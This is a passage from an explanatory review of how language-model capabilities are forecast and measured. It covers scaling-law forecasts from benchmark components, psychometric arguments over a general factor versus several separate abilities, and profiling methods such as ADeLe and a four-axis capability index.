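The fitted formulas are also a reason not to interpret the components too literally. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the first component has a weight of 5.98 and the third has a weight of 39.55. When the formula is rewritten in terms of the original benchmarks, the largest weight is 34.27, on XWinograd, which tests understanding of what pronouns refer to in several languages. An extra ten points on XWinograd would multiply the predicted odds of subtracting correctly by about 31. Subtraction probably doesn't depend much on understanding pronouns, so XWinograd is more likely a proxy for some difference in how developers trained the model families.

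Ruan and colleagues tried one to four components and found three the most reliable across tasks. If models differed in only one ability, the second and third components should add only noise. The finding is therefore evidence against the simplest version of a single general capability, but it isn't decisive. Scores on some benchmarks level off near 100% while scores on others are still at chance, and the resulting curved relations between scores can produce extra components even when there is only one ability.

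Agent benchmarks, in which a model pursues a goal over many steps, were a harder test. The developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 have not published their training compute, so only the first and third equations apply to them. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each of two benchmarks: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The remaining models scored at least ten points lower, but the forecasts still came close to the actual scores. HumanEval had the largest weight in the forecasts for both benchmarks. Success on so few models is weak evidence, however. When they held out a fifth of the AgentBench models instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

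They also predicted the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They fitted one curve to GSM8K scores for direct answers and another to scores with written reasoning. According to these curves, a model equivalent to Llama-2 7B solves about 7% of the problems directly and 17% with reasoning. For a model equivalent to Llama-2 70B, which used ten times the compute, the figures are 17% and 61%, so the gain grows from about 10 points to 44. Combining five reasoned answers into one adds only about 5 more points at the larger size.

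The forecasts for the stronger models were again accurate and better than those based on compute. The advantage was smaller on the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles. Compute alone gave reasonable forecasts there, possibly because averaging over many tasks evens out differences between model families.

### The preregistered forecasts

Researchers can adjust a method until it fits the models they held out, even without meaning to. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and committed to testing them on later models. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B.

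The forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate. On GSM8K they were reasonable overall and somewhat off for direct answers, but still better than forecasts from compute. Ruan and colleagues also fitted new formulas for three harder benchmarks, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and competition mathematics, and these too predicted scores better than compute did. They left out two of the more difficult benchmarks, the instruction-following test IFEval and the long-story test MuSR, because the existing models did too poorly on them.

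These results make it unlikely that the original success came from tuning the method to the data. But they don't show that anyone could have predicted in May how capable Llama 3.1 405B would be. The formulas could predict its scores on other tasks only after it had been tested on the ordinary benchmarks.

### Forecasts for models that do not exist yet

A developer deciding whether to train a large model needs a forecast before the model exists. The second equation could provide one, but it needs a slope and a starting level for each component in each family, and a new family may have only one small model. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, get around this by giving all families the same slopes. In their formula, the level of skill k in family f is

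skill_k = α_fk + β_k1 log(s) + β_k2 log(t) + β_k3 log(s) log(t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Only the starting level α differs between families, so one small model is enough to estimate it. Size and data enter separately because training compute, roughly 6 × s × t, cannot distinguish a large model trained on little text from a small one trained on a lot. An S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate then turns the skills into benchmark scores.

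The formula has fewer adjustable numbers because the benchmarks share skills. With three skills, 12 benchmarks and 30 families, it has 159, compared with 396 for a compute-based law fitted to each benchmark separately.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth by hiding all but the smallest model of a family and predicting the larger ones' scores. Sloth's average error was often lower than that of the compute-based laws and of an adapted version of the method by Ruan and colleagues, which predicted the components from compute. Sloth's error was also similar to or lower than that of a version with a separate formula for each benchmark, so assuming shared skills reduced accuracy little, if at all. The adapted version of Ruan and colleagues' method had no access to the larger models' benchmark scores, which the original method uses. The comparison therefore shows that Sloth is good at predicting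 the performance of untrained models, but not that it would beat the original method on models that researchers have already tested.

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) keep the shared slopes but treat each family's starting levels as random draws from a common bell-shaped distribution. Estimates for a family with little data can then draw on data from the others. This helps because their 285 models belong to 170 families, fewer than two per family on average.

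Their method also gives a 95% range for each forecast, and nearly all of these ranges contained the actual score for held-out models such as Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B. The ranges were narrow on most of the 12 benchmarks but wide on GPQA and MuSR, where scores do not rise cleanly with model size. Most of the width comes from scatter in the scores themselves, so estimating the formula more precisely would not narrow the ranges much. These results show that the stated uncertainty is about right, but Sloth's average error measures something different, so they do not settle which method is more accurate.

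Cai and colleagues criticise Ruan and colleagues for using a separate coefficient for every pair of family and benchmark, which they think leads to poor predictions. That criticism fits conventional scaling laws better, because in the three equations above, the family coefficients apply to the shared components and the benchmark weights are the same for all families.

Cai and colleagues used a criterion that penalises extra parameters and settled on four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. The families' starting levels correlated at more than 0.5 for some pairs of skills, such as logical reasoning and mathematics. These levels are what remains after accounting for size and training data, so something other than the amount of training also makes some skills rise together across families.

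The two methods give opposite advice on how to improve particular skills. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, their formulas recommend the following:

| Skill | Method | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, including mathematics | Maia Polo and colleagues | 0.93 billion | 0.18 trillion |
| Mathematics | Cai and colleagues | 0.07 billion | 2.39 trillion |
| Knowledge, including common sense | Maia Polo and colleagues | 0.16 billion | 1.04 trillion |
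| Common sense | Cai and colleagues | 1.12 billion | 0.15 trillion |

All four recommendations are at the edge of the range of model sizes or data that the researchers allowed, so they are more useful for deciding whether to favour size or data than for choosing exact amounts. But the two groups make opposite recommendations. Maia Polo and colleagues favour larger models for reasoning and more data for knowledge, while Cai and colleagues favour more data for mathematics and larger models for common sense.

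The disagreement may come partly from how the two groups define the skills. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that, even in the simplest version of their model, the scores do not determine the skills. An analyst can mix the skills in different proportions, adjust the benchmark weights to match, and get the same predictions. Maia Polo and colleagues chose a mixture that was easy to interpret, but their instruction-following skill is no longer recognisable when they use four skills instead of three. Cai and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that each of four benchmarks measures only one skill. Accurate forecasts therefore suggest that a few dimensions are enough, but they do not show which abilities those dimensions represent.

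### Where the forecasts break down

The usual relationship between compute and capability may not hold for models trained on unusual data. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 scored 44% on MMLU, the same as Llama-2 7B, with about one seventieth of the training compute. Other models had generated some of its training text, and the estimate of its compute excludes what they used. Contamination can also make the third equation's forecast too high, by raising the components without a matching gain on the harder task. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for this. Kearns's point that principal components absorb test-specific error also applies here.

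The first equation fails when benchmark scores approach their maximum. In the worked example, a model with 100 times P's compute would have components of 1.3 and 0.3, which implies a knowledge score of 117%. In practice the score would stop just below 100%, and the components would understate further progress. Analysts then have to add harder benchmarks and fit everything again.

Reasoning models cause a different problem. They work through long chains of thought before answering, so their scores depend on the compute used to answer as well as on their training. The same trained model can therefore have several sets of scores, but the second equation allows only one set for each value of C. Ruan and colleagues also left later tuning out of their estimates of C because it was usually a small part of the total, but it may not be small for models that developers train extensively to reason.

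The third equation might work better, since extra thinking time can also raise the ordinary benchmark scores. But the forecast would hold only if the extra time raised the score on the harder task by the amount the fitted weights imply. Thinking for longer probably helps more with competition mathematics than with recalling facts, so weights fitted to quick answers could be wrong for slow ones. The held-out models in all three studies date from 2024 or earlier and offer little evidence on this.

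Maia Polo and colleagues did test a simpler way to use compute at answering time, letting a model try the same question repeatedly. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, ten attempts raise the chance from 10% to 65%. They estimated p for each competition-mathematics question from the models' predicted skills, and the resulting curves closely matched the performance of three held-out models. But here a question counts as solved if any attempt is right. A reasoning model has to choose one final answer, and each of its steps depends on earlier ones, so its gains may follow a different curve.

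## The case that the general factor is a by-product of shared causes

The forecasts in the previous section require only that scores on different tests rise and fall together in a regular way, so they would work just as well if language models had no general ability. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether the general factor in human test scores is an ability or a by-product of something else, and most of their arguments apply to language models with little change.

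### What a machine "g" could mean

Psychologists call the general factor g. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two uses of the term. Psychometric g is a factor analysis result that summarizes the positive correlations between tests, and few researchers doubt that it exists. Psychological g is the single cause of those correlations, if there is one. Candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size, but psychologists have not agreed on any of them.

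*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applies the distinction to language models. If scores rise together because of a shared mechanism, such as the network design or the training task of predicting text, the general factor is closer to a causal ability. If they rise together because models learn from much the same internet text, or because newer models are better at everything, the factor is closer to a statistical summary. Something identical in all models cannot explain differences between them, so the cause has to vary, for example in how well a developer has trained the network or how much of the text a model has absorbed.

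A machine g could also measure achievement, meaning how much a model has already learned from similar material. A student who has attended more lessons does better in both history and chemistry but isn't necessarily quicker to learn a new subject.

### Spearman's hierarchy of school subjects

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared pupils' school results with how finely they could tell apart tones, lights and weights. At one preparatory school, the ability to distinguish tones correlated most strongly with classics (0.66) and French (0.65), less with English (0.54) and least with mathematics (0.45). The correlations between musical talent and the same school subjects followed almost the same order, at 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.51. Spearman called this regular ordering a hierarchy.

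A single general factor would produce such a pattern, because the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings on that factor. If classics had a loading of 0.9 and mathematics a loading of 0.6, every other test would correlate 1.5 times as strongly with classics as with mathematics. In Spearman's figures, the ratio is about 1.5 for distinguishing tones and 1.2 for musical talent, so the rule holds only roughly.

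Spearman attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature to later research. To illustrate what a correlation can mean, he gave the example of two people whose wealth rises and falls together because they own shares in the same stock, which can happen even if neither has any talent for investing.

He also knew that a shared influence can distort a correlation. In one group of children, the correlation between sharp senses and intelligence was −0.39, but it became +0.41 when he removed the effect of age. The group was too small for either figure to be reliable. The same problem arises with language models, where release date and training compute could distort the correlations between benchmark scores as age did here.

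### Thomson's dice

Spearman believed that only a general factor could produce a hierarchy. He reasoned that narrower factors, each shared by a few tests, would produce separate clusters, with high correlations within each cluster and low ones between clusters. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson replied in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) that this is true only if the narrower factors do not overlap. If one factor affects tests a, b and c and another affects c, d and e, then test c belongs to both clusters, so the clusters are no longer separate.

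Thomson used dice to prove the point. If someone throws a set of dice, leaves half of them lying and rethrows the rest, the totals of the first and second throws correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions. More generally, if two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and have s of them in common, their scores correlate at

r = s / √(n₁n₂)

For example, two tests that use 20 and 21 dice and share five correlate at 5/√420, or 0.24.

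He then designed ten imaginary tests that used 145 dice between them. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each. The other 36 counted towards several tests, but never more than five, so there was no general factor. The expected correlations still formed an excellent hierarchy. On average, they differed by only 0.016 from those of a second set of imaginary tests that did have a general factor. Thomson calculated that telling the two sets apart would take more than 1,000 test-takers.

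Thomson and his students also threw all 145 dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. They applied Spearman's criterion, which gives a perfect hierarchy a value of 1, to the resulting scores. The average value was 1.04, so Spearman's method would have found a general factor in scores that Thomson knew had none.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps to get this result. Thomson conceded that the arrangement was not random but said this did not matter, since he only wanted to show that the criterion could not detect the difference. He thought the mathematics left it entirely open whether general ability was real.

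### Random overlap

Thomson's later work, known as sampling theory, no longer needed a special arrangement. It assumes that the mind contains a large number of small independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a defence of Spearman, gives the expected correlation between two tests that draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of the elements:

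r = √(p₁p₂)

Suppose there are 1,000 elements, people differ independently in the strength of each one, and two tests each draw on a random 500. On average, the tests share about 250 elements, since half of the first test's elements also belong to the second. The covariance between the tests is 250 times the variance of one element, and each test's variance is 500 times the variance of one element. The correlation is therefore 250/500, or 0.5, even though strength in one element does not predict strength in any other.

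A table of these correlations looks more orderly when there are more elements. With 1,000 elements, the overlap between two random halves varies little, so the correlation is typically within about 0.02 of 0.5. With 20 elements, it is typically within about 0.11 of 0.5.

If five benchmarks each draw on 70% of the elements, every pair correlates at about 0.7. The earlier worked example, in which one ability explained 70% of the variance in each benchmark, gave the same correlations. Some studies of language models include more than 4,000 test-takers, so Thomson's barrier of 1,000 is no longer an obstacle. But larger samples cannot distinguish two accounts that predict the same correlations.

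Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections to sampling theory that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Second, some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while two that look similar, repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas the theory predicts general ones. The first two objections assume that we can tell which elements a test uses from how it looks. That is hard when people take the test and probably harder when language models do, because their methods may differ from ours.

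### Mutualism and process overlap

Abilities that start out unrelated can also become correlated as they develop. Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake, where clean water, plants and fish may occur together because each helps sustain the others. An ecologist who measured many lakes might find a general factor of lake quality, but this would not show that a single property of the lakes caused it.

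In their mutualism model, each ability x_i grows towards a limit K_i, and the other abilities speed up its growth and raise its final level:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

The left side is the rate of growth, a_i sets how fast the ability grows, and M_ij is how strongly ability j boosts ability i. The sum covers all the other abilities. When growth stops, the equation reduces to x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j, so each ability ends at its own limit plus the boost from the others.

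Suppose two abilities help each other equally, with M = 0.5. If both limits are 10, both abilities reach 20. If a person's first limit is 12 instead, the first ability reaches 22.7 and the second 21.3. When the limits vary independently and by the same amount across people, the final abilities correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), which is 0.8. With M = 0, they would not correlate.

In the mutualism model, g is a result of development. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) describes g as an index with no causal role, which would make it pointless to search for g in genes or the brain. If mutualism applied to language models, learning to program would help a model learn logic, and learning logic would help it program. Training one skill would then somewhat improve the other, even if no single ability were behind both.

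Process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is closer to Thomson's account because it also explains correlations by the processes that tests share, but the overlap isn't purely random. Many more tests use the processes that control attention and hold information in mind than use specialised ones, and a failure of attention or memory can cause a wrong answer even if the person has the relevant specialised skill. Under this theory, the general factor mainly reflects these widely used processes. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* groups the theory with sampling and mutualism because, under all three, psychometric g exists but is not a single cause.

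### Budgets that raise every score

Language models have a possible shared cause that people lack, because companies pay for their abilities. Suppose each developer divides its budget evenly between unrelated skills, and that work on one skill does nothing for the others. A model's score on each skill then depends on the developer's budget and on luck specific to that skill:

score = budget effect + luck

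If the budget effect has a variance of 4 across models and luck, which is independent for each benchmark, has a variance of 1, then each score has a variance of 5. The budget effect is shared by all the scores, so any two of them correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. With five benchmarks, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5, or 84%, of the variance. An analyst would see a very strong general factor even though no skill had helped any other.

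This result depends on developers having similar priorities. Suppose each developer also moves some effort from one of two skills to the other, by an amount that has variance v across developers. The shift raises one score and lowers the other, so the correlation becomes (4 − v)/(5 + v). It falls to 0.5 when v is 1 and to zero when v is 4. Budgets can therefore produce a strong general factor only if developers differ much more in how much they spend than in how they divide it between skills.

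Other shared causes work in the same way as budgets. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so models are not independent draws from a population. A sample covering several years therefore shows higher correlations. Developers also know the benchmarks and optimise for them. On the paper's scale for the general factor, scores range from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat, released in July 2023, to 100 for o1-preview, released in September 2024. But GPT-4, released a few months before Llama 2, scores 58, so release date is not the only influence.

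### The deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI contrasts the "deep" world described earlier, where one ability drives all scores, with a "contingent" world, where models have many separate abilities and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. Developers do all of this work at once because customers want models that can do many things. The budget example is a simple version of the contingent world.

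AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. But a few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks, which suggests considerable transfer between skills.

Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a weak second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models rank highest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. If improving a general ability were enough, developers would have less reason to buy such data. But specialised data could be a good way to improve a general ability, so the spending does not rule out the deep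 world.

In the deep world, models improve even on tasks their developers neglect, whereas in the contingent world someone has to pay for every gain on every benchmark, and broad progress continues only as long as investment does. Even then, developers could keep raising all the scores for a long time, since they have the money and their methods work for many kinds of data.

### Achievement rather than intelligence

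In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, the 2024 analysis described earlier, Ilić and Gignac explain why the general factor might reflect achievement rather than intelligence. Gignac had previously defined intelligence as a system's maximum capacity to complete new tasks. Developers train language models on so much text that an outsider can rarely be sure a benchmark item is new to the model. A high score may show that the model has learned similar items.

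The problem is older than language models. After IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that the win did not show intelligence, because IBM had built Watson to answer that kind of question. He proposed a challenge in which experts would write a new set of intelligence tests for computers. At the first level, programmers could supply data and algorithms after seeing the tests. At the second, the computer would have to organise the information itself using algorithms it already had. Only success at the second level would count as intelligence.

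Ilić and Gignac think current models may partly meet the second standard, because developers know that they should not train on benchmark items. But models often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases and make mistakes that people easily avoid, so Ilić and Gignac leave the question open. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* overstates their position by citing them as having concluded in favour of achievement.

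The achievement reading is compatible with general skills, since a model could acquire one, such as checking each step of an argument, entirely through training. But if the reading is correct, we can't assume that a high general factor score predicts success on tasks unlike those in the training data.

### The reply from the single-ability side

People who believe in a single general ability can reply that the rival accounts implicitly include one. Tredoux argues that if any of Thomson's elements can contribute to any test, each element is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided g into parts and called them bonds.

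The arithmetic supports part of this reply. If we add up all 1,000 elements for each person, the total correlates at √p with a test that draws on a share p of them. For a test that draws on half the elements, the correlation is √0.5, or 0.71, which equals the test's loading on the general factor. The total therefore behaves like g in a table of correlations. But nobody could improve it as a single thing, because strengthening 100 elements raises the total without raising scores on a test that uses none of them.

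Tredoux's stronger objection is that difficult problems consist of steps that depend on one another, so a collection of independent elements would need something to divide up the work and combine the partial answers. That coordination is itself a plausible general ability. He also argues that different-looking problems can often be turned into the same problem, and that machine intelligence does this with embeddings, which represent words and other data as lists of numbers. However, a common format does not guarantee that a model solves the problems with a common skill.

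Ilić and Gignac also offer some support for a shared process. Of their 12 tests, a composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96. They suggest that the precision, error correction and symbol handling needed for mathematics would also help a model on many verbal tasks. The same loading could arise if the developers who invest most in mathematics also invest most in everything else.

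### Why correlations cannot decide

Four of these accounts can explain the same correlation of 0.8 between two skills, A and B, but they predict different results when a developer trains a model on A alone.

| Account | Assumption that gives a correlation of 0.8 | Gain on B as a share of the gain on A |
|---|---|---|
| Single ability | The ability explains 80% of the variance in each skill | 100% |
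| Random overlap | Each skill draws on a random 80% of the elements | 80% |
| Mutualism | The two skills help each other with M = 0.5 | 50% |
| Separate budgets | Budgets vary four times as much as luck | 0% |

The percentages assume that training acts in the simplest way in each account, by raising the single ability, all the elements that A uses, the limit on A, or A alone, depending on the account. Real training would be more complicated, but the same correlation is compatible with anything from complete transfer between skills to none, so researchers need experiments that train one skill and test others.

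*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online research note on statistics, suggests that the geometry of a table of scores might contain information that the correlations don't. If one factor determines the expected scores on three tests, those scores must lie on a straight line when plotted in three dimensions, whereas they can lie anywhere if thousands of elements determine them. Chance errors scatter the actual scores in both cases, so the note offers this only as a possible way to tell the two explanations apart. Repeating the tests would average out the errors, but even with a single general factor, scores could still lie off the line if each test also drew on a lasting skill specific to it.

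Epoch AI proposes checking whether the general factor predicts scores on an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual. If the factor is a by-product of shared causes, developers would not have paid for that unusual skill, so scores on it should correlate only weakly with the others. But outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make generalisation look worse than it is.

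If the correlations between benchmark scores disappeared among models with equal training compute, compute would be the shared cause. That result would not show whether compute had raised the scores by improving one ability or many separate ones.

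## The case for several separate abilities

People who think language models have several separate abilities accept that these usually rise together, but they argue that a single number per model hides differences that affect what the model can do. Finding a second factor in the correlations between benchmark scores is only weak support, because chance or a ceiling on scores can also produce one. Stronger evidence would be a change to a model that improves one ability and harms another, or an extra factor that predicts scores left out of the analysis that found it.

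### Three factors in 29 early models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models, many from the time of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from the HELM benchmark collection. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers named them comprehension (33%), language modelling, which is predicting the next piece of a real text (31%), and reasoning (17%). Reasoning correlated at 0.51 with comprehension but only 0.22 with language modelling, and with so few models the true value of the second correlation could be zero.

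These shares do not rule out a strong general factor. Analysts usually rotate factors, redistributing the explained variance so that each task loads mainly on one factor, and this divides what the tasks have in common among the factors. With 27 tasks and an average correlation of 0.56, the first principal component must account for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance, so the same scores support a general factor as well as the three narrower ones.

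Instruction tuning, which is extra training in answering requests, provides better evidence. Across the 29 models, it correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling, and a single ability could not both rise and fall with tuning. OpenAI's smallest GPT-3 model scored −0.51 on the language-modelling factor, while its instruction-tuned counterpart scored −4.00. The two scored almost the same on comprehension and reasoning. At the largest size, the tuned model scored 3.11 on reasoning, against −0.02 for the original, and was also slightly better at language modelling. Tuning therefore seems to have weakened language modelling in the small model and improved reasoning in the large one, although the versions may also differ in other ways.

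The reasoning factor depends heavily on the two largest instruction-tuned OpenAI models, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the rest. The three-factor model also fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second, Bayesian analysis found nearly the same factors, but it used the same 29 models.

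### Abilities that factor analysis misses

Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Ilić found one, and Epoch AI found one clear component and a borderline second. The ADeLe Team, who developed a different way to measure abilities, attribute these different results to the samples of models. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it, so an ability that all of them have, or all of them lack, produces no factor. The team argue that this matters less for people, whose abilities have kept much the same structure for a long time, than for AI models, which developers replace every few months. The choice of tests also matters, because factor analysis cannot detect an ability that no benchmark requires.

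*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of an ability that factor analysis could miss. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures AGI using ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of factor analyses. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total.

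| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model could store new long-term memories, and this was where GPT-5 fell furthest short of people. A factor analysis of models like these would find no memory factor, because they all score zero on memory. The total score also hides the gap, since a model could score 57% by being moderately good at everything.

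The change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was also uneven. Mathematics rose by six points and reasoning by seven, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. This is hard to reconcile with a single ability that improves everything, but two models are far too few to estimate how abilities vary together. The gains in visual and auditory processing may partly reflect the kinds of input each model accepts. The scores date from October 2025, and newer models may have different profiles.

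Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in their profile from research on people, so they assumed that models have these abilities rather than discovering them. That choice makes sense for comparing models with people, which is their aim, but it makes the profile weaker evidence about the structure of the models.

The ADeLe Team also argue that a model with only one to three underlying abilities could not have an uneven profile. That does not follow, because scores can be visibly uneven even when one factor dominates, as in the earlier example of five benchmarks. When all models share the same unevenness, such as the missing memory, a single factor can still explain every difference between them.

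### How ADeLe builds an ability profile

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) avoid the sampling problem by defining the abilities before looking at any model's scores. They first described the method, ADeLe, in a 2025 preprint of the same title.

The first step is to rate what each item demands. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for this, which run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it. For example, an item might ask where a girl will look for a marble that someone has moved without her knowing. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

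GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, which gave 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample of the items and then settled on a joint rating for each. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the joint ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 acceptable.

The second step is to plot one model's success against each demand. To keep other demands from interfering, Zhou and colleagues count an item at level 4 of natural-science knowledge, say, only if none of its other demands exceeds 4. They then fit an S-shaped curve:

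P(success at demand level d) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(d − A)))

Here s is the steepness of the curve, and A is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the natural-science curve is based on 3,785 items and gives an ability of 4.3. If s were 1, the model would solve 79% of items at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

An ability defined this way is more stable than an average score. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62% of those items. If someone repeated the level-5 items 500 times, its average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Other models' results also don't affect this ability, though they do affect a model's position on a general factor or the Epoch index.

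Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models on the 18 abilities. Larger models scored much higher on the knowledge abilities. Models trained to reason at length did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information, and understanding other minds, though only about 300 items tested the last of these. Small models distilled from a reasoning model kept much of its reasoning ability but had less knowledge.

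A profile of a model's separate abilities can explain scores that look contradictory. One distilled model with 14 billion parameters scored 90.5% on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier part of a mathematics-olympiad benchmark, 59.1% on the science questions of GPQA and 13.3% on the harder olympiad part. Developers have presented all of these as tests of reasoning. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier olympiad problems but a lot of scientific knowledge, so a model that reasons well may still score low on it because it lacks that knowledge.

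The ratings also suggest one reason why benchmark scores correlate. Zhou and colleagues checked whether benchmarks contain a wide enough range of demands on the abilities their designers claim to measure. Nine of 14 benchmarks failed this check on every claimed ability, and many made substantial demands on other abilities. When every benchmark mixes several abilities, they can look like a single ability, as with Thomson's dice.

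### Predicting success on new items

Finally, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor used the 18 ratings and a nineteenth number for how hard an item is to guess, and combined many decision trees to estimate the model's chance of success. They compared these predictors with a fine-tuned language model that read the question and with a predictor that used word embeddings. The table shows each method's AUC, averaged over the 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

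| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from known tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The AUC measures how reliably a predictor ranks solved items above failed ones, not the share of correct predictions. The ratings' advantage grew as the items became less familiar, which suggests that the ratings describe something the benchmarks share. But the reasoning models became much harder to predict. On new benchmarks, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

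This is good evidence that the ratings describe what makes items hard, but weaker evidence that models have many separate abilities. Even if models differed in only one ability, a predictor could do well by adding the ratings up into one overall difficulty. Zhou and colleagues use a model's average score as a simple baseline, but that score is the same for every item and so has an AUC of 0.5. A harder test would compare the 18 ratings with one overall difficulty per item, estimated without using the new benchmarks.

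Most of the 18 demands correlate only moderately with one another across test items, so they can be told apart. This does not show that the corresponding abilities vary separately across models. Similarly, an exam can contain distinct algebra and geometry questions even if the same pupils do best at both.

The number 18 is not firmly established either. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that 11 broad dimensions, or only the six most important ones, predict about as well. But in the published version, they claim that no subset they tried predicts or explains nearly as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team add that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers select the useful ones for each model and set of tasks. The method therefore seems to need several dimensions, but these may not be the models' actual abilities.

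### A capability index with four axes

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab started from the Epoch Capabilities Index and added scores from groups of people to compare them with the models. Its first version had a single axis, which cannot put people above models on one test and below them on another. Most people easily solve the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, but even highly educated people score close to chance on GPQA questions outside their field. Many models show the opposite pattern.

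In September 2026 the lab published a version with four axes. The expected score of test-taker i on benchmark b is

c_b + (1 − c_b) / (1 + exp(−(a_b1 θ_i1 + a_b2 θ_i2 + a_b3 θ_i3 + a_b4 θ_i4 − d_b)))

Each θ is one of the test-taker's four abilities, and each a is a positive loading that sets how much the benchmark depends on that ability. As before, c is the score from guessing. The difficulty d is the weighted sum of abilities at which a test-taker scores halfway between c and 1. The fit is Bayesian, so it starts with assumptions about plausible values and produces a range for each ability instead of a single estimate.

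Under the formula, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Suppose a benchmark depends on two abilities with loadings of 1, has a difficulty of 2 and allows no guessing. A model with abilities of 4 and 0 has the same expected score, 88%, as a model with abilities of 2 and 2. If the benchmark instead required success on both abilities separately, each with a difficulty of 1, the first model's expected score would be 26% and the second's 53%. The lab tried a formula that requires success on each ability, but its repeated runs did not converge.

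The lab named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on them:

- Fluid intelligence, which the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and a visual physics test define.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning, with GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of chemistry and biology.
- Agentic capabilities, with long software and office tasks.
- Legacy question answering, with older tests on which models already score around 90%.

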